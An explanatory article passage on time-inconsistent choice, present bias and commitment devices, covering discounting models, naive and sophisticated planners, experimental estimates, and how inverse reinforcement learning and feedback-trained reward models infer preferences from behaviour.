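# Commitment devices, self-control and time inconsistency as evidence of reflective preferences

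## What time-inconsistent choice can reveal about preferences

Time inconsistency means preferring one plan in advance and another when the moment comes, despite having learned nothing relevant in between. Familiar examples are the daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets the cigarettes, and the employee who means to start saving next year but puts it off again when next year arrives. Some people who know this about themselves guard against it by locking money away or asking friends to refuse them cigarettes. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied such behaviour since the 1950s. Machine learning researchers took it up later, because systems that recommend or advise often learn what people want from records of what they do.

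Suppose a smoker says they want to quit but smokes nearly every day, though they could abstain. An observer can predict that the smoker will probably smoke tomorrow. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this case to show that a model can predict such a person's actions well and still fail to identify what the person values. The stated wish to quit doesn't settle the question either, since people profess many wishes that they would drop if they thought them through. To decide whether the smoking or the wish to quit better reflects the smoker's preferences, the observer needs some assumption about how those preferences lead to choices.

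### Revealed preference and the person who chooses both ways

Economists usually start from revealed preference, the practice of inferring preferences from choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a radical version in which choice defines preference and mental states play no role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not followed him that far, and now more commonly treat a preference as a psychological state for which choice is evidence. Both views require choices to be consistent, and the standard requirement is the weak axiom of revealed preference. It says that if a person chooses X when Y is available, they must not choose Y and not X from any other set of options that contains both. A diner who chooses tea when the menu offers tea and coffee, but coffee when the menu adds juice, violates the axiom.

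The theory represents a person by a choice function, a rule that assigns to each set of options whatever the person would pick from it. The smoker's choices don't fit such a function, so the axiom can't yet be applied to them. The smoker picks abstinence when choosing on Sunday for Monday, but picks the cigarette from the same set of options on Monday with the packet open. A theorist can remove the conflict by including the date in the description of the choice. Sunday's chooser and Monday's chooser then have separate sets of preferences, each of which may be consistent. But the observer wanted to know what the person prefers, and this gives only the preferences of a series of dated choosers.

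Ordinary changes of mood do not raise this problem. The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, illustrates the difference with a hotel room. A traveller who expects to want to watch a film on television tonight normally books a room with a set, because the later preference is the one that matters now. In the troublesome case, the traveller asks for a room without a television because they expect to want the film, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Someone who wants music in the evening and silence at breakfast does not have this problem, since at either time they are content to have the other preference satisfied when it arises.

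Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would rationalise what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They see gaps between the two in intertemporal choice and in other settings. At four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans, between 25% and 43% of employees had enrolled six months after hire when joining required an active step. When the company enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. The difference in paperwork is very unlikely to have changed how much employees cared about old age.

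### Three discount functions and one reversal

People discount the future when they give a reward less weight the longer they must wait for it. A discount function gives the weight on a reward that is d periods away. Under exponential discounting, each period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor δ (delta), so the weight is δ^d. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight is 1/(1 + kd), where k determines how steeply it falls. Quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounting gives a weight of 1 to the present and βδ^d to every later period, where β (beta) is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of all future periods by the same proportion. This additional weight on the present relative to the future is called present bias.

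Evans and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a choice between 100 dollars now and 110 dollars tomorrow, then the same choice with both payments 30 days later. The table shows the calculation, treating a period as a day and a dollar as a unit of value. The exponential and quasi-hyperbolic parameters are the ones Laibson uses to plot the curves in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*.

| Discount function | Weight on a reward d days away | Present value: 100 now against 110 tomorrow | Present value: 100 in 30 days against 110 in 31 |
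|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.97 | δ^d | 100 against 106.7 | 40.1 against 42.8 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1 + kd) | 100 against 55 | 3.23 against 3.44 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 1 if d = 0, otherwise βδ^d | 100 against 65.3 | 44.4 against 48.3 |

The exponential discounter waits for the 110 dollars in both cases. The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters take the 100 dollars when it is available at once. When the payments are 30 and 31 days away, they plan to wait, but they take the 100 dollars when the thirtieth day comes. For the hyperbolic discounter, a one-day delay halves the value of an immediate reward, and the 10% premium does not make up for that. Going from 30 days to 31 cuts the value by only about 3%, which the premium more than covers. With these numbers, the hyperbolic discounter switches to preferring the 100 dollars nine days before it is due,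 while the quasi-hyperbolic discounter keeps to the plan until the 100 dollars is available.

Time inconsistency is different from impatience, because a very impatient person can still choose consistently. An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.90, for example, takes the 100 dollars on both occasions, since 110 times 0.90 is 99.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, had already proved the general result. Suppose the weight on a future pleasure depends on how far off it is, and the person may reconsider the plan at any time. The person will then carry out the original plan if and only if the discount rate is constant. Strotz distinguishes weights that depend on the length of the wait from weights that depend on the calendar date. Only the first kind can shift merely because time has passed. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because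 it is his birthday, and that weight stays the same as the date approaches.

The same arithmetic applies to efforts as well as treats. Efforts are closer to the smoker's case, since a day without nicotine is unpleasant now and beneficial later. Beshears and colleagues take an investment that lowers utility by 4 units and raises it by 6 one period later, with β at one half and δ at 1. In advance, the person weights both the loss and the gain by one half, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1. At the moment of acting, the loss gets full weight and the investment is worth −4 + 3 = −1. The person therefore plans to invest but never does. Beshears and colleagues say that this person has "two competing sets of revealed preferences", and that economists need some further normative assumption to choose between them.

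### Binding oneself

A commitment device is an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own future choices. *Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines it by its purpose, as any arrangement a person enters into to make it easier to fulfil their own future plans. The purpose matters because many arrangements restrict people who never wanted to be restricted.

Strotz brought commitment devices into economic theory, observing that people will give up money to commit their future actions. They join Christmas savings clubs with poor returns, and Strotz chose to receive an academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although the interest would have been useful. In the same period Schelling was analysing commitment between rivals, where a negotiator gains by visibly giving up options, and by the mid-1970s he was applying that logic to a single person.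 Someone who puts the alarm clock across the room, for example, is constraining the later self who will want to stay in bed. Meanwhile the psychologist George Ainslie had found preference reversals in pigeons and then in people, and argued that the hyperbolic curve accounts for them. The philosopher Jon Elster, in a 1979 book on Ulysses and the Sirens, made the sailor tied to the mast the standard image of self-binding. Schelling also credits Elster with observing that typically one self plans ahead and constrains the other, while the other is absorbed in the present episode. Elster offered that asymmetry as a ground for deciding which self is authentic.

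In 1997 Laibson combined these ideas in a model of saving. He took the discount function from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak's work on altruism between generations and applied it to the successive selves of one consumer. The consumer holds one asset that can be spent at once and another that takes one period to sell, so today's self can prevent tomorrow's self from spending some of the money. By Laibson's count, illiquid assets such as pensions, houses and land made up more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that US households held at the end of 1994.

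Self-binding interests people who study preferences because it looks like evidence of reflective preferences, which are otherwise very hard to observe. A reflective preference is what a person endorses after informed consideration, which may differ from what they choose in the moment. It is close to what the philosopher Richard Arneson calls ideally considered preferences, the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. It differs slightly from what Beshears and colleagues call a normative preference, because a person might reflect carefully and still endorse something contrary to their interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, there seems to be no easy way to work out someone's ideally considered preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances. A commitment device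 seems to offer a way around this difficulty, because it is an observable choice about one's own later choices.

### The inference in four steps

Spelled out, the reasoning from behaviour to endorsement runs as follows.

1. A person reverses, choosing one way in advance and the other way when the moment comes.
2. The person foresees the reversal and binds themselves against it.
3. The binding shows which of the two preferences the person endorses on reflection.
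4. An observer, or a machine, may therefore serve that preference.

Calling the behaviour a reversal assumes that the two choices concern the same options and that the chooser's information has not changed. Someone who planned to wait for 110 dollars but takes 100 because the rent is unexpectedly due has not reversed in this sense, and neither has someone who now doubts that the later payment will arrive. Strotz excludes such cases by assuming that the person's original expectations about future desires and means turn out to be correct.

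Interpreting an act as self-binding assumes that the person expects to lapse and accepts the restriction for that reason. A naive agent, who wrongly expects to follow the plan, has no reason to bind themselves. Motives are often mixed. A pension locks money away but also brings tax relief, and Laibson grants that people also hold illiquid assets for their returns or for diversification. The traveller who pays extra for a disconnected television is a clearer case, because it is difficult to see why else they would pay.

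Treating a person's acceptance of a commitment device as evidence of endorsement assumes that they were adequately informed and thinking clearly when they accepted it. It also assumes that the preference they held then has an authority to represent them that their later preference lacks. This second assumption does not come from the record of their choices. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with structural estimation, one of the methods they discuss. Researchers estimate the parameters of a behavioural model, such as the strength of present bias, from data. They supply a separate set of normative axioms to determine which of those parameters count towards the person's welfare.

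Acting on the result also requires assuming that a person's endorsement of a preference entitles someone else to serve it, perhaps over the person's protest. Schelling imagines a man who has a friend promise to thwart him later, then releases the friend from the promise when the time comes. One can believe that the earlier request expressed the man's considered view and still doubt that the friend should hold him to it. American law, as Schelling describes it, generally does not enforce such requests. For example, a guest at a weight-loss farm cannot legally bind the management to keep them there once they ask to leave. Economists and philosophers dispute whether the patient self's verdict should settle questions of welfare.

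### How behaviour and ratings become a machine's objective

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward it pursues, where a reward is a numerical score for outcomes. For each candidate reward, a program computes how probable the observed actions would be if the agent were pursuing it, and favours the candidates that make those actions probable. To do this, it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how the agent's preferences produce its actions. Evans and colleagues explain that the usual model assumes people choose optimally apart from random noise, so the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αU), where U is its expected utility and a larger α means fewer mistakes. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit could have smoked or abstained on each of 100 days and smoked on 95. With α at 1 and no prior leaning towards either option, the best-fitting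 utilities put smoking ahead by the natural logarithm of 95/5, or about 2.9, and treat the five days of abstinence as mistakes. The wish to quit does not enter the calculation unless somebody changes the behavioural model.

In the common version of learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chat assistants, people compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. The developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2.9 in A's favour predicts that raters will prefer A in about 95 comparisons out of 100. The developers then train the assistant to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. For two options, this is the same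 formula that fitted the smoker's choices, and it also treats conflicting judgements as noise around a single scale of value. Ratings can also depend on when people give them. A student who asks for help with an essay may prefer the response that writes it for them tonight but, when the exam comes, wish for the one that made them practise. If the developers collect ratings only on the night, the reward model learns to favour the finished essay.

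## How naive and sophisticated agents plan

Whether people bind themselves depends on what they expect to do later as well as on what they want. Two smokers may want to quit and crave the next cigarette equally strongly, but only the one who expects to give in has a reason to hand the packet to a friend. To model this, economists treat a person as a sequence of selves, one for each period. Each self cares about later periods but controls only its own. Strotz compares this to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The eldest divides the year's income among them, knowing that he will die first and that the next oldest will then divide it differently.

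Laibson turns the saver's problem into a game of this kind, with one player for each period of life. He works backwards from the last self to find a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each self does the best it can by its own preferences, given how every later self would respond to the assets it inherits. Today's self can limit tomorrow's spending by holding illiquid assets, but it can't make tomorrow's self save any of its wages. Laibson excludes contracts that would force it to, partly because American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties larger than the other party's loss. His consumer correctly predicts how later selves will behave, while other models allow people to be wrong about this.

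### One gym, three ways of planning

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying has a reward of −1. One period later, a member can go home, with a reward of 0, or exercise, with a reward of −16 in that period and 30 in the next. The agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t), so a reward counts in full now, half as much one period away and a third as much two periods away.

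Before the agent buys the membership, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home (0) or buying and then not exercising (−1). One period later, the membership is already paid for, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0.

A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best today, takes the first step, and recalculates next period. This agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what each later self will do and chooses the best action given those predictions. They foresee that they would go home after buying, which would leave them with −1, so they never buy. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even when their current preferences oppose it. They buy and exercise.

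The resolute agent's behaviour depends on when the planning began. Someone who bought the membership a period ago exercises, while someone who already has a membership when they start planning goes home, even though both face the same choice. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) call an agent who follows the initial plan "pre-committed" and assume that this agent has some means of commitment that the naive and sophisticated agents lack.

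Skalse and Abate prove that the three kinds of planning coincide under exponential discounting. With a δ of 0.8, for example, the full plan is worth 5.4 in advance and exercising is worth 8 on arrival, so all three agents buy and exercise. Under hyperbolic discounting, the agents have identical preferences at every moment but behave differently. The naive agent joins and doesn't go, the sophisticated agent shows no interest in gyms, and the third exercises as planned. Only the naive agent's behaviour shows a reversal. Inferring what someone endorses from their behaviour starts from a reversal, and a sophisticated agent may never show one because they have already discarded the plans they would not keep. Strotz calls this consistent planning and presents it as what people do when they can't bind themselves.

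### What a binding device is worth

Suppose, before the membership goes on sale, someone offers an agent a device that guarantees the exercise. The most the agent would pay is the value of the outcome with the device minus the value of the outcome they expect without it, both judged at the time of the offer.

- The sophisticated agent expects to stay at home, which is worth 0. With the device they would get 1, so they would pay up to 1.
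- The naive agent expects to exercise anyway, which is worth 1. The device seems to add nothing, so they would pay nothing.
- The resolute agent also expects to exercise, and is right. They too would pay nothing.

The naive agent has the most to gain from the device, measured by the preferences that all three agents hold when it is offered. Without it they end up at −1, and with it they would be 2 better off. In *Doing It Now or Later*, the 1999 paper that compared the naive and sophisticated models, O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude more generally that commitment devices never change what naive people do, assuming people don't bind themselves when they are indifferent. This is because naive people expect to act later as they would now like to.

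A fine can work as well as a guarantee. Exercising is worth −1 on arrival, so a fine of more than 1 for going home, due at the door, makes the agent exercise. The sophisticated agent would gladly agree to a fine of 2 and would never pay it. The naive agent doesn't expect to pay it either and is indifferent to it, so a small discount on the membership would persuade them to sign. Signing a contract that has some other attraction therefore doesn't show that the person foresaw a lapse. If the fine were only 0.5, the naive agent would take the discount, go home and pay the fine.

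### Partial naivety

Most people seem to fall between full naivety and full sophistication. A smoker may know from experience that tomorrow will be difficult and still overrate their chances of not smoking. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) represents this with a second number, β̂ (beta-hat), which is the present bias a person expects their future selves to have. The person predicts future choices using β̂ but makes today's choice using the true β. A sophisticated person has β̂ equal to β, and a fully naive person has β̂ equal to 1. A partially naive person has a β̂ between the two, so they expect to be present-biased but underestimate how much.

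In the gym example, an agent who slightly overestimates their own β can act just as a fully naive agent would. With quasi-hyperbolic weights in place of the hyperbolic ones (β = 0.5, δ = 1), the full plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 6 in advance, but exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 on arrival. The agent predicts that exercising will be worth −16 + 30β̂ on arrival, which is positive whenever β̂ exceeds about 0.533. With a β̂ of 0.55, they buy the membership, go home without exercising, and would pay nothing for a guarantee that they exercise. With a β̂ of 0.52, they foresee the lapse and would pay up to 6 for the guarantee.

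An agent who foresees a lapse but underestimates the temptation can still choose the wrong remedy. The agent with a β̂ of 0.52 expects exercising to be worth −0.4 on arrival, so they buy the membership and accept a fine of 0.5, thinking it will get them to exercise. On arrival, exercising is worth −1, so they go home, pay the fine, and are worse off than if they had never joined.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove two similar results for procrastination. In any given situation, a person procrastinates severely only if they are naive enough. But any amount of naivety, however slight, is enough to cause severe procrastination in some situation. They conclude that economists who assume full sophistication may reach wrong conclusions even if people are mostly sophisticated.

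Their model also gives the person a menu of tasks, each with a cost on the day and a benefit on every day afterwards. Naive people plan to do the task with the greatest long-run value, but they put it off if delaying the cost matters more to them than losing a day's benefit. For example, suppose a naive person with a β of 0.9 and a δ of 0.99 can move their savings into a decent fund, at a cost of 5 and a benefit of 1 a day. Doing it today is worth about 84.1 to them and doing it tomorrow about 83.8, so they do it today. If they can also research the best fund, at a cost of 80 and a benefit of 5 a day, they plan to do that instead. But researching today is worth 365.5 and researching tomorrow about 369.8, so they put it off every day and never move the money at all. The better option stopped them from acting, though an observer who saw only the inaction might conclude that they didn't care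 about their savings.

### Four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper uses two versions of one story to show that foresight can leave a person worse off. A cinema is showing a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next Saturday, a great one the week after and a Johnny Depp film on the fourth Saturday. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the person, β is one half and δ is 1.

In the first version, the person must write a report for work on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The report brings the same later benefit whenever they write it, so only the missed film matters. In the second version, the person has a coupon for one film and can't afford another. The table compares the value of today's film with half the value of the film they expect to miss, or to see, if they wait.

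| Saturday | Report, naive | Report, sophisticated | Coupon, naive | Coupon, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 against 2.5: waits | 3 against 2.5: waits | 3 against 6.5: waits | 3 against 2.5: goes |
| 2 | 5 against 4: waits | 5 against 6.5: writes | 5 against 6.5: waits | 5 against 4: would go |
| 3 | 8 against 6.5: waits | 8 against 6.5: would wait | 8 against 6.5: goes | 8 against 6.5: would go |
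| 4 | must write | would have to write | would go | would go |

A person with no present bias would write the report on the first Saturday. The naive person puts it off three times, each time expecting to write it the following week, and misses the Depp film. The sophisticated person works backwards. They can tell that on the third Saturday they would put the report off until the fourth, so waiting past the second Saturday would mean missing the Depp film. They write it on the second Saturday and miss only the good film.

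With the coupon, a person without present bias would wait for the Depp film. The naive person intends to do the same but gives in on the third Saturday and sees the great film. The sophisticated person knows they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would compare the good film, worth 5, with half of the great film's 8, and would choose the good film. Because they foresee this too, on the first Saturday they compare the mediocre film, worth 3, with half of the good film's 5, and see the mediocre film.

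O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in one-off tasks like these the sophisticated person never acts later than the naive one. This protects the sophisticated person when the cost comes first. If X is the largest cost or reward at stake, and losses are measured with all periods weighted equally (a standard whose authority is disputed), a sophisticated person loses at most X(1 − β)/β by procrastinating, which is about 5% of X when β is 0.95. A naive person with the same slight bias can lose almost 2X if there are enough chances to delay. When the reward comes first, the two limits are reversed, and the sophisticated person can lose almost 2X.

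Foresight can even make a present-biased person look unusually diligent. In another of their examples, a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on either of the other days, while the televised sport the student would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A student without present bias chooses Saturday, when the paper's value minus the cost of missing the sport is highest. A sophisticated student with a β of one half knows that on Saturday they would put the paper off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday. Anyone who looked only at the date would infer that this student doesn't mind working early.

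### Experience as a substitute for foresight

A naive person might learn from repeated mistakes. Hu and Zhou model this learning as a series of rounds. After each round, the agent looks at what they did, assumes their later selves will do the same, and chooses the best response. With T periods after the first, the agent reaches the sophisticated strategy after at most T − 1 rounds.

Under this procedure, a person in the four-Saturday example who wrote the last report on the fourth Saturday expects that waiting will mean missing the Depp film. Half of 13 is more than 3, so they write the next report on the first Saturday, as a person without present bias would. This improvement lasts only one round. They then notice that they would also have written it on the second Saturday, conclude that they can safely wait a week, and settle into the sophisticated pattern. With the coupon, the person does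 worse each round, seeing the great film, then the good one, then the mediocre one.

The procedure is difficult because the learner has to know what they would have done on Saturdays when the choice no longer arose. O'Donoghue and Rabin also doubt that people learn so readily. They point out that people often know they are too optimistic about finishing projects, yet are still too optimistic about the current one.

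### Longer tasks

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, extend the comparison to tasks with any number of steps. They draw a task as a graph in which the points are situations and the arrows are possible steps, each with a cost. The agent must get from the start to the goal, and always sees the cost of the next step as b times its true size. A b of 2 corresponds to a β of one half.

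On any such graph, the sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times the minimum, while the naive agent's can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Suppose b is 2 and the cost of a chore starts at 1 and rises by half each day. To the naive agent, doing the chore today always looks more costly than doing it tomorrow, and after ten days of delay its cost is about 58. When the agents collect rewards instead, the naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, while the sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share. If a prize grew at the same rate as the chore's cost, the sophisticated agent would take it on the first day, when it is worth 1.

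It also matters whether agents underestimate or overestimate their own bias, b. When they face costs, agents who underestimate b can do as badly as fully naive ones, whereas agents who overestimate it as b′ incur at most b′ times the minimum cost. Kleinberg and colleagues model a commitment device as removing some arrows from the graph before the agent sets out. In the reward problems, removing a small fraction of them is enough to improve the sophisticated agent's worst case exponentially.

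They also found that a larger reward can deter a sophisticated agent from starting a task. In their example b is 2, so immediate effort feels twice as great, and the first step takes 3 units of effort. The agent can then finish at once with 3 more units, or postpone without effort and finish later with 5. If the reward is 9, the agent knows they would abandon the task after postponing, because the last step would feel like 10. They would therefore finish at once, so the whole task feels like 9 at the outset and they start. If the reward is 10, finishing later becomes acceptable, so the agent knows they would postpone. The whole task then feels like 11 at the outset, and they don't start. The agent's predictions about their own behaviour explain why they accept 9 but refuse 10, which could otherwise look like a contradiction.

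### What taking or refusing a device can show

Paying for a device that has no other attraction is evidence that a person foresees a lapse, and of what they prefer when they pay. It isn't evidence about people who turn the device down, who may do so for several reasons. A naive person expects to keep to the plan without it, a resolute person will keep to the plan without it, and a person whose preferences don't conflict has no lapse to prevent. Only the last is content in the relevant sense, and the naive person may be the one the device would help most.

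Even a sophisticated person with a self-control problem may have no use for a commitment device when it is offered. On the first of the four Saturdays, they expect to write the report on the second, which is also the date they would choose that morning, so they would pay nothing for a device. A week earlier, when all four Saturdays were in the future, they would have preferred to write it on the first and would have paid up to half the difference between 5 and 3, which is 1, to commit to that date. With the coupon, the same person would pay up to 3.5 on the first Saturday to guarantee seeing the Depp film. Whether researchers find a demand for commitment can therefore depend on when they offer the device and on whether the cost or the reward comes first.

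People can also bind themselves without buying anything. In a variant by O'Donoghue and Rabin, films worth 6, 11 and 21 are showing on three Saturdays. A sophisticated person with one coupon and a β of one half uses it on the first Saturday. If they have two coupons, must use both and can see only one film a day, they skip the first film. Skipping it forces them to see the second and third. If they saw the first, they would use the other coupon a week later and miss the best film. Skipping the first film therefore works as a commitment device, even though the person shows no demand for one.

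Strotz wanted to explain why people don't precommit more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to pay to keep their options open. In the original gym example, suppose there is some chance that an injury will raise the cost of exercising from 16 to 40, and that the agent will learn of it only on arrival. The guarantee is then worth 1 minus 12 times that chance. If the chance is greater than one in twelve, a sophisticated agent refuses even a free guarantee, despite still expecting to lapse without it.

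Evidence about naive people has to come from something other than commitment devices, and O'Donoghue and Rabin look for it in choices that no time-consistent person would make. Suppose a task can be done on one of three dates. Doing it on the first has no cost and brings a later benefit of 1. Doing it on the second has an immediate cost of 5 and brings a later benefit of 8, and doing it on the third has a cost of 1 and brings no benefit. A naive person with a β of one half passes up the first date because they plan to do the task on the second. When the second date arrives, the immediate cost of 5 outweighs half of the later benefit of 8, so they put the task off again. They end up with a cost of 1 and no benefit, although they could have had a benefit of 1 at no cost by doing the task on the first date. An observer who knows these payoffs can tell that the person's preferences changed along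 the way, even though the person never asked for a commitment device.

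## Measuring present bias

Researchers rarely know people's payoffs, so they can't often prove from a sequence of actions that someone's preferences changed. Instead they ask people in advance to choose between rewards or chores on two dates, then offer the same choice again when the first date arrives. A merely impatient person answers the same way both times, while a present-biased person shifts towards an immediate reward, or away from an immediate chore, the second time. In the beta-delta model, β cancels out of the first choice because it lowers the weight of both dates, but in the second choice it lowers the weight of the later date only. The difference between the two answers therefore measures β, provided nothing else relevant has changed.

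### Why a single questionnaire is not enough

Many studies question people on only one day. Researchers ask them to choose between 100 dollars now and a larger sum in a week, and also between 100 dollars in four weeks and a larger sum in five. If people demand more for waiting in the first case, the researchers infer that those people would abandon their plans. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) separates three properties of preferences to show that this inference needs an extra assumption.

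- Stationarity concerns choices made on one day. Moving both payments later by the same amount does not change which one the person prefers.
- Time invariance concerns the same question asked on different days. Someone who would wait a week for 103 dollars instead of taking 100 today would also do so if asked a month from now.
- Time consistency concerns the same two dated payments. The person ranks them the same way whenever they are asked.

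Any two of these properties imply the third. The questionnaire tests only stationarity, so it reveals time inconsistency only if preferences are also time invariant, which they may not be. A student who doubts that the experimenter will come back with the money has reason to take 100 dollars today. The same student may be happy to wait from week four to week five, because an experimenter who turns up in week four will probably turn up in week five too. If the student still prefers to wait when week four arrives, they have violated stationarity without changing their mind. Another student may satisfy stationarity by choosing to wait in both questions, but then change their mind in week four because they have run out of cash.

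Halevy tested all three properties with first-year economics students in Vancouver. Each student stated the smallest payment they would accept in place of 100 dollars a week earlier. At the start, they compared now with next week (A) and week four with week five (B), and in week four they made the second comparison again (C). A coin toss decided whether the advance choice or the later one would count. The table classifies the 117 students in the main sample.

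| Answers | Properties satisfied | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A = B = C | All three | 41 |
| A = C, B differs | Time invariance only | 12 |
| A = B, C differs | Stationarity only | 25 |
| B = C, A differs | Time consistency only | 15 |
| All differ | None | 24 |

A questionnaire would have recorded only A and B, and would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students, because 25 who looked consistent later changed their minds and 15 who looked inconsistent did not. Of the 61 whose answers changed between B and C, 37 became less patient, a share Halevy could not statistically distinguish from half. Eighteen of those 37 had taken the immediate 100 dollars on every line of at least one list, as a student short of cash would. Some answers also changed by only one dollar, and if those changes are ignored, the share of time-consistent students rises from 48% to 60%.

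### Work instead of money

Money is an awkward reward for these experiments because people do not have to spend it on the day they get it. Someone with savings or a credit card can accept the larger, later payment and still buy dinner tonight. Their choice then reflects the interest rates available to them more than their taste for immediate pleasure. Participants cannot save or borrow effort in the same way, so putting off a dull task does make their day easier.

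Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, asked students at Berkeley to schedule dull work over seven weeks. The jobs were transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows of Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. In week 1 the students divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, and in week 2 they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers. The exchange rate varied: a task done in week 2 saved between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. The computer then picked one decision at random for them to carry out. Everyone who finished received 100 dollars in week 7, so the schedule did not affect their pay. Each week they had to do ten tasks of each job before choosing, so they had the same recent experience of the work both times.

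The 80 students in the main sample assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 in advance, but only 24.1 when week 2 came, a cut of about 9%. To estimate β from this, Augenblick and colleagues also had to estimate how quickly effort becomes more unpleasant as it accumulates, which they inferred from how students responded to the exchange rates. They estimate β for effort at 0.89. By their estimates, a person with this β who must do 50 tasks at an even exchange rate would plan 25 for each week, but when the first week came would want to do about 21 that week and 29 the next.

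The same students also divided 20 dollars between dates, with immediate payments in cash. Their β for money was 0.97, or 0.99 when the analysis included only three-week delays. A student's bias over money was almost uncorrelated with their bias over effort, so a test with cash would not have identified the students who put off work. Based on their estimated β for effort, 56% of the students were present-biased, but 29% were biased the other way and did more of the work early than they had planned.

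Halevy objects that the setting of the effort choices changed along with the date, since students made the first choice in the laboratory and the second online. Students at home, with other things to do, might choose differently for that reason alone. Reddinger (2025) argues that using a random draw to decide which choice counts would make the bias look too small, because the immediate task is then uncertain. In Reddinger's experiment, workers divided thirty to fifty minutes of work between two weeks and showed far greater present bias when the consequence of their choice was certain.

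### Predicted and actual effort

A change of plan shows how strongly people are biased but not whether they expected to change it. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, measured both. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted what they would choose on those dates. A naive person predicts that they will choose what they want in advance, while a sophisticated person correctly predicts what they will choose.

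Participants wanted 10–12% fewer tasks in the present than on any future date, which gives a β of 0.83. They took little account of this in their predictions. Another version of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* estimates that participants understood 9–18% of their present bias. In the notation for partial naivety, someone whose β is 0.83 would then have a β̂ between about 0.97 and 0.98. Participants also showed signs of projection bias, the tendency to predict future tastes from present ones.

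Cerrone and colleagues (2026) found that people foresaw much more of their present bias. They point out that Augenblick and Rabin's estimates assume people have the same bias, and the same awareness of it, for work and pay. To separate the two, they ran a three-day online experiment that paid everyone on the third day, so that pay was immediate for some choices and delayed for others. The 80 participants in the final sample chose about 4.2 fewer tasks (14%) when the work was immediate, and predicted a drop of about 3.1. Estimates of β for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, and those of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88. β for money was statistically indistinguishable from 1.

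The assumption about work and pay doesn't explain the disagreement. When Cerrone and colleagues imposed it on their own data, participants looked more aware of their bias. Other differences may matter more. Their participants forecast only their choices for the next day, which is probably easier than forecasting further ahead, and Cerrone and colleagues excluded those with the most erratic answers. With 80 people, they couldn't distinguish the predicted drop from the actual one, so their data don't rule out full sophistication.

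### Estimates across studies

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all using the method in which people divide a budget between two dates. On average people were present-biased, but the estimates varied widely, mainly depending on whether the reward was money. The meta-analysis found modest signs that researchers reported results selectively, in a way that exaggerated present bias. Correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

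*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covers 86 studies that used more than one method. After correction for selective reporting, its estimate of β is 0.94 for money (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). The estimate for effort falls between those for money and for rewards that people consume, such as food.

Present bias over money is therefore small on average, though not zero, and it may depend on who takes part. In an experiment with Chinese teenagers, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found that participants took 7% more money and 4.2% more food on the earlier date when they decided on that day than when they decided in advance. Cheung and colleagues suggest that some careful studies find no bias over money because their better-off participants had few self-control problems.

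### Learning something in between

All these estimates treat a change of plan as a change of preference. But between the two choices people also learn how hungry, tired or busy they are. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, prove that such surprises can lead to more revisions in one direction than in the other.

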